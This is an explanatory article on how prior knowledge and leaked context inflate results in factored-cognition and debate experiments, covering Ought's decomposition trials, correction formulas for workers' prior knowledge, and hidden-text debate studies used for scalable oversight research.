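# Preventing leakage of global context and prior knowledge in task decomposition experiments

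## What is a node in a decomposition experiment supposed to know?

A decomposition experiment starts with a question that no single participant can answer under the rules. The participants split it into a tree of smaller questions, and each goes to a worker, human or AI, who sees only that piece of the problem. The experimenters want to find out whether the workers' answers can be combined into a good answer to the original question.

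The best-documented experiments with people come from Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco that ran them from 2018 to 2020 under the name "factored cognition". Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes solving difficult problems through small contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture". The experiments depend on that condition, because a worker who knows the big picture can answer the large question directly, and a good answer at the top is then no evidence that the decomposition contributed to it.

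### The hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by splitting them, level by level, into self-contained subtasks that are easier than the original. A cognitive task is one that ends in information or an answer, such as solving a mathematics problem or summarising a story. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans gave roughly this formulation, which they called loose, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), a report on one of Ought's first experiments. They explained "self-contained" with the example of a hard physics problem. Someone who has never seen the problem, and who need not know that it concerns physics, should be able to solve a self-contained piece of it. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, the engineer who designs the battery knows that the company is building a car. On its project page, Ought left open which tasks, if any, could not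 be solved this way.

The time limit for each worker has varied. Ought assumed fifteen minutes in its 2018 planning documents, the programmers in the experiment Goldhaber and Evans wrote up had ten, and workers in most of Ought's first online sessions with several users had about ninety seconds per question. The limit has to be short enough that nobody can work out the whole problem alone.

AI researchers care about this because of scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises one proposal, iterated amplification, as building the training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. If people who each understand only a fragment can together reach judgments beyond any one of them, they can check work that none of them could check alone. But the method can't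 help them supervise a system that knows more than all of them if it works only when someone in the tree already knows the answer.

### One question, one worker, one page

In 2018, Ought described its basic unit, a workspace, which belongs to one question and one person. The person can write notes in a scratchpad, send out subquestions, and reply. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for a different person with the same options. A budget attached to each question limits how far the resulting tree grows. The workspaces are isolated from one another, except that questions go down the tree and answers come back up.

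Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives an example in which the first worker receives "What is 351 * 5019?" The worker asks for 300 * 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 * 5019 and gets 250,950. The third subquestion is "What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019?", and the first worker returns its answer, 1,761,669, as the reply. Whoever answered the third subquestion could not tell that the addition was part of a multiplication.

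The isolation also has to hold for a single worker over time. A worker keeps thinking while waiting for answers to subquestions, so pausing the clock would give them more time than the design allows. Ought preferred to have a new worker take over the same workspace whenever an answer arrived, which meant losing any thoughts the previous worker hadn't written down. Ought judged that loss acceptable as long as workers could leave notes. In this ideal, a node consists of what its workspace holds, and any competent person could take over the work.

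One practical reason for this strictness was that Ought hoped eventually to train machines on records of what people did in these workspaces. If a step depends on something the worker knows that never appears in the workspace, the record contains the answer without the information that produced it.

### The car crash

This scheme is limited if questions can contain only plain text. Ought gave the example "Why did the protagonist crash the car in book X", which the scheme can't handle because nobody can paste a whole book into a question. The solution was the pointer, a reference that a worker can pass on, or open if the rules allow, without copying the content it refers to.

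Ought left the example there, but it is easy to continue. Suppose that the protagonist wrecked the car on purpose, for the insurance money, and that the book never states this outright. In chapter 9 he is in debt and asks an agent what his policy pays. The crash comes in chapter 14. A tree for the question might look like this:

| Node | Question the worker receives | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Why did the protagonist crash the car in book X? | The question, an unopened pointer to the book, and the answers from the nodes below |
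| Search (one node per chapter) | Does a car crash happen in this chapter? | One chapter |
| Scene | What does the driver do just before the crash in this passage? | One page of chapter 14 |
| Motive (one node per earlier chapter) | Does anything here give the driver a reason to wreck the car, or to lose control of it? | One chapter |
| Weighing | A driver did this before a crash, and these things happened earlier. What is the likeliest reason for the crash? | The short answers from the scene and motive nodes, with no access to the book |

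The window is the information the design intends a node's worker to have. It may differ from what appears on the worker's screen, and even more from what the worker knows. In this tree, no worker reads the book, and the weighing worker does not learn its title.

Experimenters often set the size of a window with a bandwidth limit, a cap on the characters a node may read or write. Ought (2018) found that time limits alone made participants frantic, and gave 400 characters in and out as an example of a bandwidth limit. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought 2020) describes an experiment on film reviews in which different participants judged different steps of an argument. Participants who checked a claim directly against the review saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal. Those who checked whether smaller claims added up to a larger one saw up to 400 characters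 of claims and 200 of rebuttal. The report lists this mismatch among the experiment's flaws because it makes it harder to tell whether any gain came from the extra steps or the extra text.

### Producing an answer and judging one

The car-crash tree is an example of factored generation because it produces an answer. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, where the tree evaluates answers supplied by someone else. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the difference with an example. The generation task is to list all the nouns in a sentence, and the evaluation task is to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the generation task. For book X, the root question would become a choice between "he fell asleep at the wheel" and "he wanted the insurance money".

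Ought gave several reasons for switching from generating answers to evaluating them. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Generation trees also became extremely large for interesting tasks, though evaluation trees turned out to grow large too. And where experts could already give good answers, it seemed wasteful to rebuild their abilities out of small pieces.

Evaluation needs someone who knows more than the person judging, and Ought created that difference artificially. In a June 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, its founder and president, illustrated this with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. Some participants read the article and acted as experts. The questioner, who had not read it, had to decide whether the ship would have failed for fundamental reasons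 or could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Without the article, the two answers look about equally plausible. The questioner could ask the experts smaller questions, such as what the best argument for one answer was and whether a particular claim in that argument was true, until the choice came down to comparing two quotations.

By October 2019 this game had fairly exact rules. A judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole text, which was now typically a music album review. Two experts had the full text, one honest and the other trying to trick the judge into accepting a wrong answer. Neither could lie about what was in the text or where a quotation appeared. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which started a new round in which a different judge had to choose between an honest and a malicious reply. A branch ended when a judge decided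 without asking further questions.

An expert is someone who has read the hidden text (a source document that only some participants may read) and who argues or answers. A judge has not read it and must decide. Ought's 2018 generation experiments added the oracle, a participant with an unlimited budget and full background information who answers some of the subquestions directly. Oracles saved time, which mattered because sessions lasted an hour and a reading-comprehension question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours as a tree. Ought therefore gave oracles the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. In the car-crash tree, an oracle could reply "chapter 14", since nobody doubts that people can find a crash by looking through chapters one at a time. Giving an oracle the weighing node would defeat the purpose of the experiment,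 because a failure there would be informative.

Experts and oracles have windows that cover the whole text, so what they know is not a leak. But a single message from one of them could give the full answer to workers who should not have it.

### What counts as leakage

Ought's earliest informal trials had no real isolation. In July 2018, Ought (2018) reported that it had so far tried its software only with single users, each of whom worked through a whole tree alone. The software showed windows on the screen, but the same person worked at every node. Ought planned sessions with about five participants to learn how much harder decomposition becomes with "true isolation".

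Leakage is information that reaches a node from outside its window and bears on its answer. Learning the colour of the book's cover, for example, is not leakage if the question is why the car crashed. Ought's term "information contamination", which appears in the film-review report, covers a narrower case, in which a participant who has worked on other steps of the same tree may judge a step differently than they would have with no context. The test for any kind of leak is whether the worker would have answered differently with the window alone. Nobody can observe this directly, because the worker has already seen the extra information.

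General knowledge is not leakage. The weighing worker has to know that insurers pay out for wrecked cars and that tired people drive badly, or the node is useless. As one of its simplifications, Ought's early theoretical work *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* assumes that every worker has the same background knowledge. Real workers differ, but the knowledge that matters for leakage is item-specific, meaning what a worker already knows about this particular text or question. Some knowledge falls in between, as when a worker has never opened book X but knows that the author's other novels are all about fraud.

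Information that the design passes on purpose is not a leak either. The weighing node receives the information about the insurance policy because the motive node found it and sent it up, as planned. So whether a fact is a leak depends on the design. In the Relay experiment that Goldhaber and Evans wrote up, programmers took ten-minute turns on a mathematical puzzle, and each newcomer got the full problem along with the notes and code of everyone before. Relay players were therefore supposed to know the overall task. In Mosaic, the web application Ought used for its trees, users saw their own node and not the rest of the tree, so a worker who learnt the root question would have learnt something the design was meant to withhold.

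A node can also guess correctly without any leak. If the root worker writes that the protagonist did it for money before any answers have come back, that worker has received nothing from outside the window. Guessing is easier still in factored evaluation, where a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by chance. Lucky guesses and leaks can both raise the score, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

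Information can get past the window by several routes, and the car-crash tree has room for all of them.

- **A source already read:** the weighing worker read book X years ago, recognises the plot from the two short summaries, and answers from memory of the ending.
- **Telling wording:** the root worker asks "Does chapter 9 show that he needed the insurance money?" where a neutral question would do, and the person who receives it can say yes without opening the chapter.
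- **Pointers and shared notes:** a worker whose job is one page of chapter 14 opens a pointer to the entire book, or finds "it's insurance fraud" in a strategy document that all the participants share.
- **Memory of other nodes:** the person who handled chapter 9 an hour ago gets the weighing node next, and still remembers details that the short answer left out.
- **Experimenters' expectations:** a staff member who knows the right answer, and hopes the method will work, drafts the two rival answers for a judge and makes the true one sound a little more convincing.

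## How does a leak inflate a result, and how can the inflation be measured?

How much a leak inflates a result depends mainly on where it enters the tree. Suppose a root question splits into four subquestions, and the tree gets the root question right exactly when all four answers are right. If each answer is independently right 80% of the time, the tree gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of its root questions right.

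Now suppose that one root worker in five already knows the answer. Those workers can ignore whatever comes back from below, and they are always right. The other 80% still depend on the subquestions and are right 41% of the time, so the score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.41, or about 53%, even though the workers lower down have done no better than before.

| Who knows what in advance | Tree's score |
|---|---|
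| Nobody knows anything | 41% |
| One worker in five knows the answer to one subquestion | 43% |
| Every worker knows the answer to one subquestion | 51% |
| One root worker in five knows the answer to the root question | 53% |

A leaf is a node that answers its question without sending out subquestions. If everyone at one leaf already knows its answer, the other three subquestions must still be answered correctly, so the score is 0.8³. A root worker who already knows the answer to the root question needs none of the four subquestions, so a leak at the root bypasses the whole tree. The same happens if a worker lower down recognises the root question and sends up its answer, provided the root worker believes it.

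The inflation from a root leak equals the share of workers who know the answer times the share of questions the tree would have missed, here 0.2 × 0.59, or 12 points. A leak therefore adds most where the decomposition works worst. A tree with ten such subquestions would score 11% unaided and 29% with the same leak. Ought hoped to show eventually that accuracy improves as trees get deeper, but this leak would keep accuracy at or above 20% at every depth, which could hide a decline.

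Root leaks are probably rarer than leaf leaks, since a person is more likely to know one fact than the answer to a question that combines several. There is some evidence for this in language models. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) reports that every model tested could answer some questions without the supporting documents, but scores generally fell as the questions needed more steps. Scores also fell when the models had the documents, so part of the drop comes from the questions being harder.

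### Correcting for what workers already know

Call the share of root questions whose answer the worker already knows *k*, and the tree's accuracy on the remaining questions *p*. If workers always get the known ones right, the observed score is k + (1 − k)p. Solving for p gives

p = (observed − k) / (1 − k).

With an observed score of 53% and a k of 20%, p comes back to 41%.

The experimenter gets k from a no-window baseline, the accuracy of workers who see the question but none of the information meant to answer it. Some of them will be right by luck, so this baseline, *b*, is larger than k. On a four-option question, workers who know nothing still pick the right option a quarter of the time, which makes b = k + 0.25(1 − k), and therefore

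k = (b − 0.25) / 0.75.

On four-option questions, a baseline of 40% means that workers know 20% of the answers and guess another 20% correctly. With two options the formula becomes k = 2b − 1, and with free-text answers, where guesses are rarely correct, k is close to b. Lucky guesses also count toward p, so a tree that contributed nothing would still have a p of 25% on four-option questions.

Real baselines can be much higher than 40%. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave eleven language models four-option questions from RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, with and without the passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of them, answered 96.3% correctly with the passages and 67.4% without, which makes k about 57%. If it were the root worker in a decomposition experiment on RACE and the tree scored 75%, the corrected score would be 42%.

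The correction is imprecise when there are few questions. In Ought's film-review experiment, participants who saw only the claim guessed correctly on 20 of 51 reviews, which gives a k below zero. This k is best read as zero, but with 51 two-option questions, chance can shift b by about 14 percentage points in either direction and k by about 28.

### What the correction takes for granted

The correction gives the tree's accuracy on questions that workers did not know. Reading it as accuracy on all the questions assumes that the known ones are no easier than the rest. Suppose that without prior knowledge the tree would get 60% of the known questions right and 36% of the others. With k at 20%, its true accuracy over the whole set is about 41%. The observed score is 49%, which the formula corrects to 36%, five points too low.

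This is probably the usual direction of the error. *MGAL* (2026), a test of language models on long documents, reports that average accuracy over twelve models fell from 73% to 31% when the documents were missing. The models could still answer questions about well-known public facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria, but failed on details particular to a document. Well-known facts also tend to be easy to find and recognise. Some questions, however, are well known because they are hard, such as puzzles famous for fooling people, and for these the formula gives too high a figure.

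The formula also depends on workers getting known items right inside the tree. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) reports that models correctly answered 16 to 36% of questions about Mexican regulations from memory and 97 to 100% with the relevant text. No model got a question right from memory and then wrong with the text. This is not conclusive, because scores with the text were so close to perfect that such a reversal could have happened in only six cases.

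Material that does not support the answer can lower a model's accuracy. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) studied AI agents that answer obscure questions by searching the web. On one set of these questions, six models working from memory got 26.1% right on average, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The researchers then gave the models a search engine after removing every document that supported the answer. The average dropped to 6.2%, so the agents had abandoned many answers they could give from memory. A root worker who receives four bad subanswers might do the same. The leak would then add less than k suggests, and the correction would subtract too much.

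### When a leak cancels in a comparison

Experimenters often care more about whether a tree beats an alternative, such as one person working alone under the same limits, than about the tree's score. If the same share k of workers know the answer in both conditions, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − k). With k = 0.2, true scores of 41% for the tree and 30% for the lone worker become 53% and 44%, and the gap shrinks from eleven points to nine. The better condition still scores higher, but the experimenters need more data to detect the difference.

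Medical researchers have long dealt with a related problem, also called contamination, in which patients in the control group receive the treatment. The protocol for *Evaluation of a decision aid for prenatal testing of fetal abnormalities* assigned whole doctors, rather than individual women, to each group because sharing the aid would dilute the difference between the groups. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers 234 articles on mental-health trials, found that typically around one in eight control participants received the active treatment. If the treatment helps them as much as anyone, the measured effect is an eighth too small.

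In a psychology experiment, the loss can be harder to predict. *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* reports a study in which people completed the same twelve tasks twice, between a few days and a month apart. Effects were markedly smaller the second time, and shrank most among people who had switched conditions. Those people had seen both sides of the comparison, like a judge who evaluates a claim after working on the evidence for a rival claim.

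A leak into only one condition does not cancel out. Suppose lone workers score 45% and the tree's true score is 41%. If a fifth of the tree's root workers know the answer and none of the lone workers do, the tree appears to win by about eight points when it should lose by four. Trees are also more exposed to leaks than lone workers because they use more people. If each person has a one-in-five chance of knowing the answer, a group of five has a 67% chance of including someone who knows it.

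Comparisons between AI models have the same problem, since one model may know much more than another. LiveBrowseComp reports that on BrowseComp, an older set of web-search questions, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% from memory and 73.0% with search, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% and 69.8%. MiniMax's score with search is slightly higher, but the correction gives it 51% on the questions it did not know, against 62% for DeepSeek. LiveBrowseComp also introduces new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous ninety days, and no model could answer more than 2% of them from memory. With search, DeepSeek averaged 38.3% on these and MiniMax 28.0%, the order the correction predicts.

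### Taking the window away

Researchers who build reading tests for computers were slow to adopt the no-window baseline. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) complained that many popular datasets had been released without reporting how well a model could do while ignoring the question or the passage. They took five datasets and replaced either the question or the passage in each example. In the question-only version, the model got a random passage, or gibberish with the possible answers scattered through it, and in the passage-only version it got a random question.

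Some models scored well with part of the input missing. The Children's Book Test shows twenty sentences from a story and asks for the word missing from the twenty-first. When that word was a verb, one model did better without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). On 14 of the 20 tasks in another dataset, bAbI, passage-only models scored above 50%. SQuAD, in which the answer is a phrase from a paragraph, held up well, with exact answers falling from 70.7% to 0.6% when the model had only the question. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that anyone who publishes a dataset, or an improved method for one, report question-only and passage-only baselines. Without them, nobody can tell whether a new method is better at matching passages to questions. Similarly, an experimenter who credits a tree's score to its structure needs baselines to tell whether the structure is responsible.

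Their models had learnt from the datasets, so a high question-only score mostly reflected regularities in the questions. Current language models were trained on a large part of the internet and may have learnt the source as well. For 49.7% of 3,972 questions about long articles (a dataset called QuALITY), at least two of the three Google models in the study by Eltahir and colleagues answered correctly without the articles. Guessing would give 15.6%. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four small open models still score only 2 to 6% on SQuAD without the paragraph. The baseline can be close to zero when the material is invented. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) cites a test built largely on fictional or altered material, of which GPT-5.1 solved under 1% without the accompanying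 text.

The baseline b captures anything that lets a worker answer from the question alone, but it cannot separate the causes. *OKBench* (2025) used four-option questions on fresh news, and even small models beat the 25% guessing rate without the article because some of the stories had been running for months. In *EpiQAL* (2026), a test on epidemiology papers, several strong models fell to nearly zero on factual recall without the paper, but they did better on the parts where the answer options contained hints. A high b therefore does not show that a worker has already read the source, and hints in a question's wording need to be measured separately.

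A baseline score also depends on how the experimenter asks the questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models questions about images and videos without supplying them, and the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. When the researchers told one of the models, GPT-5.1, that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A baseline that openly asks workers to guess may therefore underestimate k.

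Throwing out every question that someone answered correctly without the window, instead of applying the correction, also removes questions that were answered by luck. Asadi and colleagues dropped any question that at least one of three models got right blind, which left 240 of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images. Three models picking at random would between them get about half of such questions right, so many of the discarded questions must have been lucky guesses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) applied a similar rule with five models and flagged 61% of its multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% that pure guessing would flag.

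The questions that survive are also a biased sample, because they are the ones the models guessed wrong. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full microscopy set with images and 43.8% without. On the surviving questions, with images, it scored 15.4%, worse than random picking. The correction formula gives 45% from the same data. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute. Eltahir and colleagues used a better procedure for QuALITY. They dropped questions only when two of three models got them right, then checked the remainder on a model not used in the screening. That model still scored 33% without the articles, so a few questions that models could answer from prior knowledge probably remained.

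Even a perfect baseline cannot detect information that arrives during the experiment, such as a colleague's note, a pointer opened by mistake or the memory of another node. It also misses knowledge that a worker recalls only after seeing the window. For example, a worker may recall nothing when asked "Why did the protagonist crash the car?" and then recognise the novel from a single page of chapter 14.

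### Giving the worker somebody else's window

An experimenter can instead keep the question and replace the window with one from another item. In the car-crash tree, the worker who should read chapter 9 gets a chapter from a different novel, with the same question about whether anything gives the driver a reason to wreck the car. If the answer still mentions insurance money, that detail came from memory, from the wording of the question or from another worker. The test works at any node. Because the worker still has the usual amount of text to read, the test can expose people who skim the window and answer from elsewhere.

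Kaushik and Lipton's random passages were an early version of this swap test. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) instead pairs each question with the options of another, on the reasoning that a model that reads the question should then score at chance. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) swaps passages but discards pairs in which the borrowed passage supports the same answer as the original, since a model that read the passage and a model that ignored it would give the same reply.

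A wrong answer after a swap is only weak evidence that the worker didn't know the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues on six language models, where an unrelated passage made the models disregard a known answer in over 60% of cases. The web-search agents lost their answers in much the same way. So k estimated from a swapped window will often be too low, and the no-window baseline gives a better estimate. A right answer after a swap is much more informative, because the worker produced it despite the distraction. Swaps cause another problem with human workers, since somebody who gets a review of the wrong film will probably notice and may treat every later task with suspicion.

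### Comparing exposed workers with fresh ones

These two tests measure what workers pick up from earlier tasks only if the experimenter also compares workers who have had that exposure with workers who have not. Psychologists have plenty of such data from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) describes how often workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had seen these puzzles before. It cites a study in which 40.7% of people new to the bat-and-ball problem solved it, compared with 73.8% of those who had seen it.

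If newcomers' accuracy is p and the experienced group's accuracy is the observed score, the correction formula gives a k of 56%, which would mean that exposure had supplied the answer to more than half of the people who would otherwise have missed it. But the groups were self-selected, and people who have come across a famous puzzle may be better at puzzles anyway. In another experiment that Woike describes, 62 people worked through 110 problems in a row, 50 of them variants of the bat-and-ball problem. Fourteen people were right throughout, and only ten of the other 48 improved. People apparently learn less from repetition alone than the first comparison suggests, and the rest of the gap between the groups could come from selection or from people looking up the answer.

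Puzzles with short, memorable answers are also close to a worst case. A judge weighing quotations from a film review, for example, has no such answer to remember. *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a paper on how researchers could make better use of Mechanical Turk, reports that few studies show earlier exposure changing what workers do there.

The comparison measures leaks even when nobody has identified their route, because it picks up any difference between the groups. It misses whatever both groups know. For example, a worker who read book X at school counts as fresh if this is their first node in the tree. The sorting problem is easy to solve in a decomposition experiment because the organisers assign the work, so they can choose at random which workers handle another node of the same tree first.

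When the worker is an AI model, the organisers can clear its record of earlier nodes, but they can't make it unlearn its training data. They can write new questions instead, but these may be harder than the old ones. LiveBrowseComp checked this with people, who solved 30% of the old questions and 31% of the new ones using only web search. The eleven models tested, all with search tools, scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions.

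## Does hiding the source text keep workers ignorant of it?

Writing questions that nobody can answer from memory is expensive, so many experimenters instead hide a text from the judge and let only the experts read it. This gap in knowledge represents the one between an AI system and its human supervisor, since the system may know things that the supervisor can't look up.

The design takes little time, because anyone can become an expert on a short story in half an hour. Experimenters can also score the judge, which they could not do on a question nobody can answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues object that the judge's handicap is artificial. They expect advanced AI to surpass people in reasoning and mathematics as well as factual knowledge, while hiding a text reproduces only a gap in information.

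Hiding a text also controls only what the judge reads during the experiment, so experimenters need to measure how much their judges already know about it. Some have done this much more carefully than others.

### Album reviews and a malicious expert

The reviews in Ought's 2019 game came from the music website Pitchfork, and the root question was what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge had to tell the honest expert from the malicious one with only 650 characters of reading and six questions, and could trust only the quotations, which Ought guaranteed to be genuine.

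By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably, partly because the trees grew so large. One ran for more than two months without reaching an answer at the root. Its 42 subquestions produced 195 assignments for 22 participants, almost nine each, so the 650-character limit on each judge did not limit what each person learned about the review. To get trees to finish, Ought introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path and conceded the rest.

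The October update does not report how often judges would have picked the honest answer before asking any questions. This baseline matters because a malicious expert has to invent an opinion for the reviewer, and that opinion may sound wrong to anyone who reads music reviews. Ought did notice that participants' strategies had become too closely fitted to the Pitchfork setting. People who play the same game for months learn what such reviews are like, even if they never see a whole one.

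### Fifty-one film reviews

The film-review experiment of January 2020 included a no-window baseline. An expert read a randomly chosen review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert picked quotations to rebut the argument.

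Ought prepared each case in three versions:

- **Depth 0:** the judge saw the root claim and nothing else.
- **Depth 1:** the judge saw the root claim with supporting and rebutting quotations.
- **Depth 2:** the expert supported the root claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. Some judges saw the root claim with the smaller claims and had to assume that these were true. Others saw one smaller claim with its quotations.

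At least four judges assessed each step, and each gave a probability. Ought combined their answers by taking a percentile and comparing it with a threshold. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%. Ought accepted a root claim only if every step in the tree passed. This suited its priority of not accepting false claims, even if that meant rejecting many true ones.

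Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 51 trees, with 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. Its main analysis used the 49 trees in which every step had enough judgments, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones.

The depth-0 judges gave a median probability of 50% to true and false claims alike. When they had to choose, they were right on only 20 of the 51 claims. Even if their true accuracy were 53%, about the highest that fits this result, k would be only 6%.

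This is good evidence that judges could not answer from the root claim, but weaker evidence that they did not know the reviews. The example claims Ought published refer to "the film" or "the movie" without naming it, so a devoted reader of Ebert would have had little to recognise. That reader might still have recognised the film from a quotation at depth 1.

The table gives results with the settings Ought chose for each depth. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees.

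| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The judges at depth 0, who had seen no evidence, had the best precision in the table. Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. At depth 0, the chosen setting accepted two claims, both true. Two claims drawn at random would both be true almost a quarter of the time, and the search could try thousands of settings, so this precision means little. The 55% accuracy also means little, since rejecting every claim would have scored 51%.

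The depth-2 result is harder to explain by luck. Eleven claims drawn at random would include ten or more true ones less than once in 500 draws. The search over settings makes this weaker evidence, though it's hard to say by how much. At the same depth, precision fell to 60% and accuracy to 59% with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 55%, no better than that of the ignorant judges. Choosing the settings on half of the trees and testing them on the other half would have given a fairer figure, but a very rough one, with about 25 trees in each half.

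One finding depends less on this tuning. Nine trees with false root claims contained a step whose 25th-percentile judgment was below 25%, compared with one tree with a true root claim. So judges who saw a fragment of a bad argument sometimes noticed it was bad.

The depth-0 baseline can't detect contamination, because a tree with only one claim has no other steps for a judge to remember. Depth-1 trees also have only one step. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, with about seven or eight judgments per step, and many participants judged several steps of the same tree. If remembering other steps helped them, it raised only the depth-2 score, which Ought hoped would be highest. Some depth-2 judges also had more to read, and Ought's staff wrote the claims.

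Even with these possible advantages, depth 2 beat depth 1 by only four percentage points, and Ought concluded that its results did not show whether the two differed. Only the comparison between depths 1 and 2 tests whether dividing the work helps, because the rise from 55% at depth 0 to 65% at depth 1 mostly shows that people judge a claim better when they see some evidence.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

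Researchers have used hidden texts more often to test debate, in which two experts argue for opposite answers before a judge. Most of these experiments have no tree, but they also need to keep the judge ignorant of the text. Many use QuALITY, the dataset of questions about long texts that Eltahir and colleagues screened. They draw mainly on its science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. Each question comes with four answers, but experimenters usually keep only the correct one and a tempting wrong one, so a random guess is right half the time.

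The earliest of these experiments only partly hid the text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges see the entire story, typically about 5,000 words, for 90 seconds. Judges who had only the story answered 62.5% to 70.2% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 72.3–74.0% when judges also saw quotations chosen by people who had read the story, but fell to 67.7–71.7% when written arguments were added as well.

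Nobody in this experiment answered without the story, so the 62.5% to 70.2% accuracy doesn't separate guessing from skimming. A judge who can find the right page in 90 seconds also has less need of a debate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment. The arguments again made no significant difference, but this study also had no condition without the story.

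In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the story. Debaters, most of them students from New York University's debate team, could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and a debate revealed 3.5% of the story on average. To prevent less obvious leaks, the researchers had each person judge only one question about any story. They also showed the judge the two latest speeches only after both had arrived, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write.

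Judges reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 74% in consultancy, where a single expert argues for a randomly assigned answer. Instead of using a separate group of judges without a debate, the study had each judge state a probability before reading any arguments. In 91% of debates, that probability was between 45% and 55%.

This is a weaker measure than a no-window baseline. The scoring rule rewarded the judge's final probability and penalized extra rounds, so a judge with a slight hunch at the start had little reason to report it. People who have to choose an answer may do better than their stated probabilities suggest.

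That seems to have happened in the next large experiment on these stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked "naive" judges to choose between the two answers without seeing the story or a debate. Humans were right 60% of the time and language models 48%. After a debate between two AI models, humans were right 88% of the time and language models 76%.

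Hiding the story worked for the models, so their results need no correction. For the humans, the formula gives a k of 20% and a corrected accuracy of 85%. The human judges probably had not read these obscure stories. More likely, the wording of some questions and answers favoured the right choice, or the 60% baseline is partly noise. Either way, the debates clearly helped, and the baseline accounts for only a few points of the result.

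Khan and colleagues also tested a model judge that had the full story, and it scored 92.5%. Debate closed about 28 of the 45 points between that score and the score of a judge with neither the story nor a debate.

Kenton and colleagues pointed out that, in the results of Khan and colleagues, judges did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Much of that gain may therefore have come from the experts finding the right passages. The design allows this, since the quotations are part of the judge's context, but it means that the judge saw the parts of the hidden text that mattered.

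Kenton and colleagues repeated the design on three tasks, the first of which was QuALITY. The second, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the researchers warned that the article "may be unnecessary" because language models probably know many of the facts already. The third used difficult science questions, with an expert's explanation of the correct answer as the hidden text. Debate beat the judge's unaided answers for every judge model except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the hidden text directly beat debate for all of them.

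They also ran debates on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and debate helped the judge little or not at all. A leak makes a hidden-text experiment more like these tasks, because a judge who remembers the story no longer depends on the debaters. The judge's accuracy would rise, and the measured benefit of debate would probably shrink.

| Experiment | What the judge saw besides the question | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with debate |
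|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Whole story for 90 seconds, quotations, arguments | Not measured | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Story, quotations, arguments and counter-arguments, five minutes per judgment | Not measured | 72–73% |
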